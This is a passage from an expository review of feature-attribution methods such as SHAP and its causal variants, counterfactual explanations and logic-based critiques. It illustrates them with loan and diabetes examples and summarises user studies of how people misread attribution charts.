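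A second example is more worrying, because the feature does matter. Martin and Haufe simulated patients' body-mass index (BMI), fasting glucose and average blood sugar. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative, so a doctor could conclude that it protects against the disease. Its cc-Shapley values were positive. In real data on eight proteins, PKC had a slightly positive relation to the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley preserved the positive relation.

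The other causal methods handle the breakfast problem less well. Do-Shapley values give zero to both features, since neither breakfast nor the reading causes diabetes, and a doctor would learn nothing from that. Causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative value, because they explain the model's output, which depends on both inputs. Asymmetric values work here if they are computed for diabetes itself instead of the prediction. But Martin and Haufe find them inconsistent when one feature lies between another and the outcome, because the distant feature gets credit if it is a cause of the outcome and none if it is an effect.

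cc-Shapley values generally lack completeness. The method also requires two new models for every combination of a feature and a group of other features, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

Whether breakfast should get an attribution of zero depends on the question. A patient with a reading of 130 might ask why the model predicts that she is probably healthy. "Because you had a large breakfast" is the right answer, and breakfast's ordinary negative value supports it. That value misleads only people who read it as a fact about what causes diabetes.

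### Attribution to arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that the earlier methods go wrong by intervening on whole features. In the loan example, income depends partly on the job, so setting income to its actual value gives income credit for the part that came from the job. Asymmetric values avoid this by always putting the job first, but then the job never gets credit for what it adds once income is known.

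Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the graph as a player. When an arrow joins, it passes on the actual value of the feature it starts from, while that feature's other arrows pass on values drawn from the population until they join too. Arrows into a feature have to join before arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the arrows that leave it.

In their example, X1 is a random number between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus a second random number between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of X1 and X2. They explain the case where X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, compared with a baseline of zero. Causal Shapley values are 3/4 for X1 and 5/4 for X2. DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2, on the grounds that most of X2's value comes from X1. Asymmetric values would also be 3/2 and 1/2, so DAG-SHAP and the asymmetric version don't differ in this example. They differ slightly in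 the loan model, where DAG-SHAP attributes −14.7 to applicant A's job and −1.3 to income, while the asymmetric version attributes −16 and 0.

Sun and colleagues report much smaller errors than other methods on three datasets. These are the average errors with a neural network:

| | Simulated data | Census income | Wages of young men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
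| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

But an attribution has no true value to compare against, so they had to construct one. They split features into copies with one outgoing arrow each, computed asymmetric causal values for the copies and added them up. This procedure is almost the definition of DAG-SHAP, so the low errors mainly show that the sampling works. Each method does best when judged by its own standard, as in the dispute over marginal and conditional values.

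The method in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. According to Sun and colleagues, it divides the overall uncertainty in an outcome instead of explaining a single prediction, and it needs stronger assumptions about the random influences on each variable.

### When a model's response shows a cause in the world

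Without a causal graph, people may still want to treat the model as a stand-in for the world: change an input, see how the prediction moves, and conclude that the feature affects the outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when this is legitimate. They switch a feature on and off, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that the average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

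- the data include every relevant variable;
- no input is an effect of the outcome;
- the model has learned the outcome's true probabilities given the inputs;
- the variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it, so no effects cancel out by coincidence.

The diabetes example violates the second condition because blood glucose is an effect of diabetes. Ice cream sales predict drownings without causing them because hot weather increases both, so a model with no data on hot weather violates the first condition. Even when all the conditions hold, the test finds only direct causes, so a steady job that affects repayment only through income would get an attribution of zero.

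In simulations that met the conditions, Cheng and colleagues typically recovered 93% to 99% of the direct causes. That share fell to 84% to 99% when some variables were hidden but the data still contained a cause or an effect of each hidden cause. When direct causes were missing altogether, it fell to 69% to 86%, and the models also became less accurate. Their measure apparently counts only the true causes found, so it wouldn't show how many features the test wrongly flagged.

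However, accuracy alone does not guarantee that the inputs with the largest effects in a model describe direct causes. On simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, were both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest effects all described damage to the car or theft, which are direct causes of the claim's cost. In the random forest, the inputs with the fourth and fifth largest effects described the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause.

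According to Jung and colleagues, SHAP's marginal Shapley values match do-Shapley values if the outcome is the model's own output and the features don't affect one another. Credit data seldom meet these conditions when the outcome is repayment. Income, employment and debt affect each other, and people default for reasons that no application form records, such as a later illness. A bank that uses SHAP to advise customers how to become more reliable borrowers therefore assumes far more than one that uses it to describe its model.

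### The missing graph

The usual objection to the world-causal view is that hardly anyone knows the causal graph. Frye and colleagues concede that knowing the full causal model is exceedingly rare in machine learning, since datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, but they reply that partial knowledge is still useful. Heskes and colleagues agree. For the bike model, Heskes and colleagues specified only that the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather, but they also had to state whether a hidden cause or mutual influence links the features in each related group. Bucur (2025), one of Heskes's co-authors, recommends using causal information in SHAP when it is available, a weaker claim than that every attribution needs it.

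Algorithms can sometimes infer the causal graph from data. Martin and Haufe did this for 3,000 simulated linear models and still removed most of the collider bias. But they generated the data with the kind of noise their algorithm requires, and they acknowledge that finding a valid graph is usually hard and often takes expert knowledge.

A wrong graph can make the attributions wrong. In the loan example, suppose the arrow runs from income to the job instead, perhaps because people with savings can wait for a permanent position. The data could be the same, but A's asymmetric attributions would change from −16 for the job and 0 for income to 0 for the job and −16 for income, so A would be given a different reason. Heskes and colleagues found that an arrow can change the attributions even when it stands for no effect. In their example, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs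 is 1. Each input gets 1/4, but if someone declares that X1 comes before X2, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although X1 has no effect on X2. Causal Shapley values don't change in this case, and for A they stay at −8 each whichever way the arrow points. For B they do change, from −24 and +8 to −18 and +2.

Even when the graph is correct, facts about the world can hide what the model does. When X2 causes X1, the asymmetric version gives zero to the only input the model uses. This would make it hard to check the moving company's software for discrimination, because a feature could get credit either because the software uses it or only because it affects something the software uses. The clerk's typing error is a harder case. If the applicant earns 30,000 but the form says 3,000, an attribution that traces her "low income" to her job history would be false, because nothing in her working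 life explains the entry.

Reporting direct and indirect effects separately answers part of this objection. An input that the model ignores always has a direct effect of zero, so an auditor could see that its influence comes through other features. But the split doesn't restore the credit that an input loses to its causes. In the copied-feature example, the direct effect of X1 is 1/2 in the marginal version, 1/4 in the causal version and zero in the asymmetric one, even though the model only outputs X1. A bank that wanted to tell an applicant which inputs its model used and what caused those inputs would do better to give her the marginal attributions and a separate account of the causes in the world, including the graph it assumed.

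## The view that people need counterfactual and selected explanations instead

The causal views disagree about which causes an attribution should count. Other critics think that settling the disagreement would do little for someone who was refused a loan. She wants to know which few facts led to the refusal, or what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan, and an attribution gives her a number for every feature instead.

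### Averaging over every contrast

Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value averages many marginal contributions, each of which is a contrast between a group of features and the same group plus one more. In a model with 20 features, each attribution averages more than half a million of these contrasts. They doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people who explain things to each other treat some contrasts as more meaningful than others.

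They illustrate the point with Lipton's example about beetles. Members of one species grow longer wings if they live at certain temperatures and carry either of two mutations. Suppose someone asks why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't. Lipton prefers to cite the temperature because it is necessary for long wings. Neither mutation is necessary, since the other would have the same effect. He would cite the temperature even if we knew which mutation the beetle had.

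A Shapley calculation gives every factor a share. When a long-winged beetle with both mutations is compared with a beetle that has neither and lives at another temperature, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. Temperature has the largest share, so someone who read only the longest bar on the chart would still get Lipton's answer. But if the long-winged beetle has only one of the mutations, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so their bars are the same length.

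Lipton's preference depends on the comparison, though. If the short-winged beetle lived at the same temperature, the mutation would explain the difference and the temperature couldn't. So the example is a good argument against averaging over contrasts, but it doesn't show that necessary causes always make better explanations.

### What would have changed the decision

The best-known alternative to attributions is the counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get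 a better one next time, without having to learn how the model works.

Many changes would reverse most decisions, so Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. Their method searches for an altered input c that minimises

loss(f(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x)

where x is the actual input, f is the model and y is the desired output. The first term is small when the model's output for c is close to y, and the second is small when c is close to x. The number λ sets how much closeness matters.

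In the loan model, the bank would tell applicant B, who has a steady job, that it would have approved the loan if B's income were high. Applicant A would need both a high income and a steady job. If A knows that the bank looked for the smallest change, A can infer that neither would have been enough alone. A's SHAP chart, which has two equal bars of −5, doesn't show this.

These explanations depend on the cut-off of 60, which SHAP does not use. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) makes the general point that counterfactuals explain a decision, while feature importance explains a predicted score. In its example of a job applicant, the counterfactual singles out the programming language Python. SHAP ranks Python below other features, but changing those might not get the applicant an interview.

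Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the theory of knowledge. They argue that q explains why someone believes p if that person would stop believing p on learning that q was false, even if the belief is unfounded. If someone trusts a colleague only because he is a Capricorn, the counterfactual describes that belief correctly without implying anything about Capricorns. Likewise, a bank's counterfactual describes how its model uses an applicant's income, and may be true even if income has no effect on repayment.

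### Necessary and sufficient features

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use counterfactuals to check whether the features that attributions rank highly deserve their place. They start from Halpern's work on actual causes and measure two things:

- Necessity is how often the output changes when only this feature changes.
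- Sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when this feature keeps its value and the others vary.

The loan model shows how these measures differ from Shapley values:

| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's low income | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| A's lack of a steady job | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| B's low income | 1 | 1 | −15 |
| B's steady job | 0 | 1/2 | +5 |

A low income guarantees a refusal for both applicants, but only B would have been approved with a higher income. Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, whereas LIME and SHAP come closer to measuring sufficiency, so a good explanation needs to cover both necessity and sufficiency.

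They tested LIME and SHAP on models of income, loan repayment and credit risk, using 200 cases from each dataset. To measure a feature's necessity, they let a search program change only that one highly ranked feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let the program change all the others, and recorded how far its success rate fell.

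On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero on German-Credit and on the income data. It was usually below 20% even on the Lending Club data, which was dominated by one feature, the loan grade that the lender assigns to indicate how likely a borrower is to repay.

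The test's design partly explains this result. The program could change 17 features at once in one condition but only one in the other, which gave the features outside the top three a large advantage. When a prediction depends a little on many features, no single feature will be necessary or sufficient, however good the ranking. Mothilal and colleagues also found that features with higher attributions were generally more necessary, with one exception in LIME's ranking for the income data. The results show that the top-ranked feature may not be the decisive reason for a prediction, but they don't show that the ranking is wrong.

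Counterfactuals can also be used to rank features by how often each one changes across a set of them. Mothilal and colleagues tried this with DiCE, which generates varied counterfactuals, and with their own version of Wachter's method. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE ranked highest in 98% of cases were 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. But DiCE's rankings agreed less with those from Wachter's method than LIME's and SHAP's did.

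The methods disagreed more about a model that used over 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit an emergency patient. DiCE ranked triage information highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. Someone checking this model could reach quite different conclusions depending on the method.

### Explanations as rules

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject Shapley values as a basis for explanation. They use two kinds of explanation from logic. An abductive explanation answers "why?" with a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?" with a set of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. Neither set includes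 superfluous features.

Applicant A's refusal has two abductive explanations, low income and no steady job, because either alone guarantees a refusal. The only contrastive explanation contains both, since both would have to change for A to be approved. For B, low income is the only explanation of either kind.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and they show that the same features appear in contrastive explanations. B's steady job appears in neither kind, so it is irrelevant to the refusal, yet its Shapley value is +5.

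Irrelevant features can even get the largest Shapley values. In one of their examples, a model has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 1, so the output is 0.

The first three inputs guarantee this output, because three 1s are too many whatever the fourth input is. Changing any one of them to 0 would change the output to 1, but the fourth input is irrelevant because changing it to 0 would make no difference.

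To find its Shapley value, suppose that the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The value depends only on how many of the other three are already known to be 1:

| Other inputs known | Expected output, fourth unknown | Expected output, fourth known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

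When the order is random, each row is equally likely, so the fourth input gets the average of the last column, about 0.17. The attributions must add up to −3/16, the difference between the output and its mean, so each of the other inputs gets about −0.12. The fourth input therefore has the longest bar, although it is the only irrelevant one.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, covers every non-constant yes/no function of four inputs. An irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value in more than 99% of them and outranked a relevant one in more than 55%, but ranked first in only 1.9%. Trained models are not a random sample of these functions, so the percentages don't measure how often SHAP charts mislead in practice.

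The arithmetic is correct. Learning that the fourth input is 1 raises the expected output, because the output can be 1 only when that input is 1. A Shapley value reflects what the feature does in other cases as well, while logical relevance concerns only what determines this prediction. This difference alone doesn't refute Shapley values. But Huang and Marques-Silva reply that supporters of Shapley values advertise them as measuring a feature's influence on the prediction, and they quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence gets zero.

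Comparing B with an approved applicant who has a steady job removes the +5, but choosing better reference cases doesn't always solve the problem, as an example in *Explainability is Not a Game* shows. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will join. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for science and humanities students.

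For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, but its Shapley value is 0, while her subject gets −0.50 and her urban home +0.08. If we compare her only with an urban arts student who isn't in the honours programme, for whom the prediction is 7, honours status gets −2.5 and studying science gets −3.5. Her subject still counts for more because switching the arts student to science would lower the prediction from 7 to 0. Although the comparison is now between two particular students, the Shapley formula still averages over a student who is neither of them.

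*Explainability is Not a Game* concludes that the foundations of SHAP scores need revision and points to alternatives, including a "formal feature attribution" by Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey. One can also keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff, so that a group of features has a payoff of 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then adds nothing to any group, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. A's two shortcomings get 1/2 each, B's low income gets 1, and the student's honours status gets 1.

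This repair has downsides. The chart would no longer show B that a steady job counts in an applicant's favour. Checking logical guarantees can also take a lot of computation, which *Explainability is Not a Game* concedes is a drawback of the logic-based approach.

### When one change brings another

Wachter's counterfactuals change some features and hold the others constant, which may be impossible in practice. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adapts an example in which a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal the applicant's initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is 25,000 short. Their income would have to rise to just over 100,000 if savings stayed the same, but only to just over 85,000 if savings rose with income.

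The second figure makes a better target, but an applicant who hears only that figure might spend some savings and miss it. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which features it holds fixed and which ones the applicant should leave alone. He draws a similar distinction between three ways in which a set of feature values can be sufficient for an outcome:

- Weakly sufficient: the values produce the outcome as long as nobody interferes with the other features.
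- Directly sufficient: they produce the outcome whatever values the other features take.
- Strongly sufficient: they produce the outcome as long as nobody interferes with certain named features, whatever happens to the rest.

An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for approval, because they lead to savings of 40,000. They are not directly sufficient, because an applicant who then spent 20,000 would be refused. They are strongly sufficient if savings are among the things to leave alone.

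Beckers defines an actual cause as a factor that is part of a sufficient explanation with nothing superfluous in it, where changing the factor's value would not have made the explanation better. Suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which put it out and save the building. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival if the sprinklers work. But it isn't a cause of the survival, because without a fire the building would have survived whether or not the sprinklers worked.

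He then proves that many of these distinctions disappear if no feature affects another. The three kinds of sufficiency become equivalent, and so do the different ways of reading a counterfactual. Every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is then an actual cause, relative to some alternative value.

Entries on a form meet this condition, so a bank can explain what the model did without choosing among Beckers's definitions. It does have to choose among them when it advises an applicant. Beckers considers feature attributions appropriate for explaining a model's behaviour and objects only to using them as a guide to action.

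Counterfactual explanations and actual causes differ even when the features are independent. A's low income is an actual cause of the refusal because it guarantees a refusal, and a high income wouldn't guarantee one. But it isn't a counterfactual explanation, because raising A's income alone wouldn't change the decision. Applicants like A can therefore use both kinds of answer.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

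White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, accept that explanations should be contrastive but deny that a counterfactual instance is sufficient. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000 and tells him it would have approved the loan at $35,000. He can't tell whether the model ignored every increase below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't learn which features mattered most or how they interact.

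The same gap could hurt applicant B. After hearing that a high income would have secured the loan, B might leave a steady job for a better-paid temporary one, and the bank would refuse the next application too. Wachter's definition holds all other variables constant, but B would have to understand that this includes the job, which is not in the explanation.

White and Garcez follow Woodward in saying that an explanation should give a generalisation that relates the inputs to the output and supports the counterfactuals. They note that Wachter and colleagues gave no argument for applying an idea about knowledge to explanation. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour near the case being explained and checks it against real counterfactuals. For one person in census data, the model gave a 26% chance of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married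 raised the model's estimate to 57%, while the equation predicted 61%. CLEAR reports the difference as an error.

This argument doesn't favour SHAP, since SHAP values don't directly give the effect of changing a feature either. White and Garcez also concede that the equations may be too complex for most people, and that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most. For that purpose, an attribution chart is a reasonable start.

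Another problem is that most decisions have many counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues admit this and often favour offering several, since the smallest change may not be the most useful. In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual closest to the original case only 64% of the time. After further research, they built a model of how people weigh up the changes, and it predicted the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time.

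People also seem to care whether they could make the change. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on several qualities, and feasibility and trust best predicted their overall satisfaction. A bank can't judge feasibility from the distance between two rows of data. Some methods give a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of a single point, which *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes as a possible way to give users more agency.

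### Letting the person choose the contrast

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, combines feature attributions with counterfactuals. He objects that a single counterfactual suggests too much certainty, because small differences in distance from the original case may be only noise. He adds that dozens of counterfactuals are hard to take in, but Shapley values can summarise them. The user chooses the outcome to compare with, any features to hold constant, and how the rest may vary. The method then computes attributions relative to the cases that meet these conditions.

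Merrick and Taly had recommended choosing reference cases to suit the question. Watson also considers the beliefs and goals of the person receiving the explanation. He selects the group of reference cases whose attributions lead to the choice with the highest expected benefit for that person. He proves that no other attribution method satisfies both this condition and the usual Shapley axioms.

He illustrates it with two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical medical data and the same high predicted progression of their diabetes. Bert would happily cut down on fat but not on carbohydrates, and Ernie the reverse. Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. The two patients get different attributions:

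| | Bert | Ernie |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 94.9 | 42.6 |
| Blood pressure | 29.2 | 66.9 |

Each patient's chart gives most weight to the problem that his preferred diet would address. This is sensible as advice but odd as an explanation of the prediction, because neither man's taste in food was an input to the model. Van Fraassen would say that the two men asked different questions, and their charts do use different comparison groups. But if they don't know this, Bert may think the model relied mainly on his weight, and Ernie may think it relied mainly on his blood pressure.

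An auditor's choice of contrast is easier to defend. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and examined 264 defendants with high predicted risk. He compared them with 356 defendants aged 33 or under who had previous offences but below-average risk scores. With a marginal value function, this narrower comparison revealed a larger gap between Black and white defendants in the attribution to race than the whole dataset did.

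### Whether counterfactuals help people

Designers have proposed more than a hundred ways to generate counterfactuals but have rarely tested them on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21% of which included user testing. They ran a controlled experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive.

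Participants saw a person's sex, weight, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full, and guessed whether the app would classify the person as over the limit. After each of the first 40 guesses, they saw the correct answer and a message that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

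| | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. Counterfactuals had a clearer advantage in satisfaction and trust, where causal explanations scored lowest.

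The wording may account for some of this. Both explanations named the same feature, but only the counterfactual gave a value on the other side of the limit. Someone who has just seen the number of units learns almost nothing from "Because he drank 4 units", and people may resent being told what they already know, as Grice's maxims would suggest. A causal explanation that stated the app's rule might have done better.

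Counterfactual and causal explanations are sometimes nearly the same. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared the two in a study of 17 people, using scenarios about smart buildings. When nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, the explanations differed only in wording. A bank would face the same problem if it refused someone because of her age, which she can't change.

Neither experiment included feature attributions, so neither shows that an applicant would learn more from a counterfactual than from a SHAP chart. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study that comes closer to that comparison. In it, people were better at spotting unfair treatment of individuals when the explanation described how the inputs would have to differ to change the decision than when they got one of several other kinds, including lists of how each feature influenced the decision.

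In a study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses, people who saw contrastive rules felt that they understood the app better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its recommendations, and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

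## The view that attributions are sound but misread, and what user studies show

Many people who build attribution methods would agree that a SHAP chart doesn't tell a rejected applicant everything she wants to know, but they don't consider this a fault in the chart. In their view, attributions give developers the accurate summary they need of how a model uses its inputs. Problems arise when people treat that summary as the answer to a causal question it wasn't designed to answer, and the remedy is better labelling.

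The SHAP documentation includes an article that makes this case. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, who include SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, warn in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* that correlations don't become causal just because SHAP makes them visible. They simulate a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they can compare the patterns in the SHAP values with the true effects:

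| When this is higher | SHAP values for renewal | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Higher | None |
| Discount | Lower | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | Higher | None |
| Strength of the economy | Higher | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs and report more of them. They also renew more often. Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The company advertises most to heavy users and after upgrades, so the model can use advertising as a stand-in for usage and upgrades, which do affect renewals. SHAP correctly shows the effect of the economy because the economy is unrelated to the other features.

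A finance department that only wants to forecast revenue can use the model despite these problems. But a team that wants to keep more customers needs to know what causes them to renew, and bugs don't, even though the model associates them with renewal. Dillon and colleagues advise such a team to use methods designed to estimate causal effects. For advertising, they subtract what usage and the other recorded influences predict from both ad spending and renewals, then test whether the remainders are related. They find no evidence of an effect. This method works for advertising because the company records everything that drives its ad spending. Customers' need for the product, which the company doesn't record, distorts the results for bugs and discounts.

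Attributions are useful in this story because the odd result for bugs shows a developer what the model has learned and leads the developer to talk with business partners, who can explain it. The warning also concerns only causes in the world, so someone who thinks attributions give the causes of a model's output can accept it. Dillon and colleagues themselves describe the top features as "driving the model's prediction".

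Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP as a way to help people understand why a model makes a certain prediction, so it is harder to accept that nobody ever offered attributions as answers to why-questions. If Lewis is right about explanation, people who ask why are asking about causes.

### Sentences that attributions don't support

Sarpong and Commey list three statements that they say have appeared in published applied papers, and argue that no standard attribution method supports any of them without strong extra assumptions. Adapted to applicant B, who has a steady job but a low income, they are:

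- "B's low income caused the prediction."
- "Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution."
- "Income matters more than job history for whether people repay."

The claim about raising a feature fails in the loan model. B's income has an attribution of −15, but a high income would raise B's score by 40. Applicant A lacks both a high income and a steady job. A's income has an attribution of −5, but changing income alone would not change A's score.

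The claim about repayment confuses what the model relies on with what causes people to repay. A lender's model may rely on home ownership to predict repayment, even though giving people houses doesn't make them repay.

Sarpong and Commey seem too strict about the claim that B's income caused the prediction. Anyone who can run the model can enter a high income for B and see the score change. The attribution doesn't establish this, though, because conditional attributions can give credit to an input the model never uses. Huang and Marques-Silva also found cases where the largest Shapley value belonged to an input that made no difference to the prediction.

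To prevent such mistakes, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Among other things, researchers should report the exact output they are explaining, the baseline, the value function, the number of samples, and the results of tests that compare the attributions with the model's behaviour. Reporting the baseline alone would prevent much of the confusion, because B's chart looks quite different when the baseline is an approved applicant instead of the average one.

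Causal misreading falls under only one of the checklist's ten items, which asks researchers to state the known ways their method can fail in their setting. In their credit-risk example, Sarpong and Commey note under this item that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, but they don't warn against reading the attributions as causes. A busy researcher could easily omit that warning too. The checklist is also a proposal for authors and reviewers, so a loan applicant would benefit only if her bank adopted something like it.

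### Natural explanations and faithful ones

Defenders of attributions can also use the psychological findings to support their view. If people like short explanations that fit what they already believe, a method designed to please them may mislead them. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose work Sarpong and Commey discuss, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects what the model does, from a plausible one, which looks right to people. They argue that researchers who study language models often confuse the two.

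Suppose an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. An explanation that highlights the cow would hide this mistake, yet most people would think it looked better than one that highlights the grass, and it would score perfectly against hand-drawn outlines of cows.

Some plausible explanations are unfaithful. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which should change any explanation of what a network has learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method that highlights parts of an image, failed this check. They also describe the reverse problem in tests on text: attribution methods that do well on technical measures often miss the words that people mark as evidence.

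This is a good argument against judging explanations by how much people like them, but a weaker one against selecting causes or stating a contrast. "The bank would have approved you if your income had been high" is shorter and more natural than B's chart, and it is true of the model. An explanation can leave things out and stay faithful if what remains is true and answers the question. The danger is in choosing the contents to suit the listener's tastes, as when Watson's two diabetes patients received different charts for the same prediction because one liked carbohydrates and the other liked fat.

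Defenders also can't assume that attributions are faithful. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they use different baselines and value functions, so they measure different things.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of direct interventions, using features that a sparse autoencoder had identified inside a model. A sparse autoencoder separates a network's activity into more interpretable parts. Most of the apparent links between attributions and causal effects disappeared after statistical correction. SHAP's agreement with other attribution methods did not indicate that it agreed with the causal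 effects. Attributions for single cases were better at showing an effect's direction, but averaging them across cases removed this advantage. Attributions detected an added sentiment signal well above chance but couldn't locate where one had been deleted.

These results don't prove that SHAP miscalculates. A Shapley value is an average, so it can differ from the effect of changing one feature alone, as it does for A's income. But anyone who says that attributions summarise a model accurately has to specify which average they mean, and a reader who doesn't know which one it is may still draw false conclusions from correct numbers.

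### What applicants read into a chart

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied those conclusions in a setting close to the loan example. A neural network scored applications for a higher credit limit using six features, such as the percentage of repayments made on time. An applicant called Alex scored 31, below the 50 needed for approval.

They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. Each person looked at a SHAP chart of Alex's score and answered four questions:

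- Which features affected the score most?
- Did a particular feature raise or lower it?
- Would a higher value of that feature bring a higher score?
- What could Alex change to reach 50?

People generally read the chart correctly on the first two questions, which it answers, but they rarely said that it doesn't answer the others. Four of the nine took the sign and size of a feature's contribution to show how changing that feature would affect the score, and three used the directions of the bars to work out what Alex should do. One reasoned that because three features had counted against Alex, their values must be low and he should raise them. This could be harmful advice, because one of the six features was the percentage of available credit already used.

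Other kinds of explanation led to similar mistakes, which gives some support to the misreading view. When shown a counterfactual, seven of the nine participants assumed that the features it changed were the most important. When shown curves of how the score would change with each feature, all nine judged importance from the curves' shape or steepness, though neither shows importance.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". A chart doesn't show the calculation behind it, but people need to know something about that calculation to tell which conclusions follow. When they don't, they make a guess that seems reasonable. Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help, even though the set contained the answer to every question. One person inferred the most important features from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart matched, and took this as confirmation that the curves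 show importance.

The online study had 316 participants, half of whom saw SHAP charts and half the response curves. One group received only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation and why. A third group had a chatbot that did this and then showed them an explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then took a test about two new applicants, this time without the chatbot. Six of the ten questions couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

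| | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also adds a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

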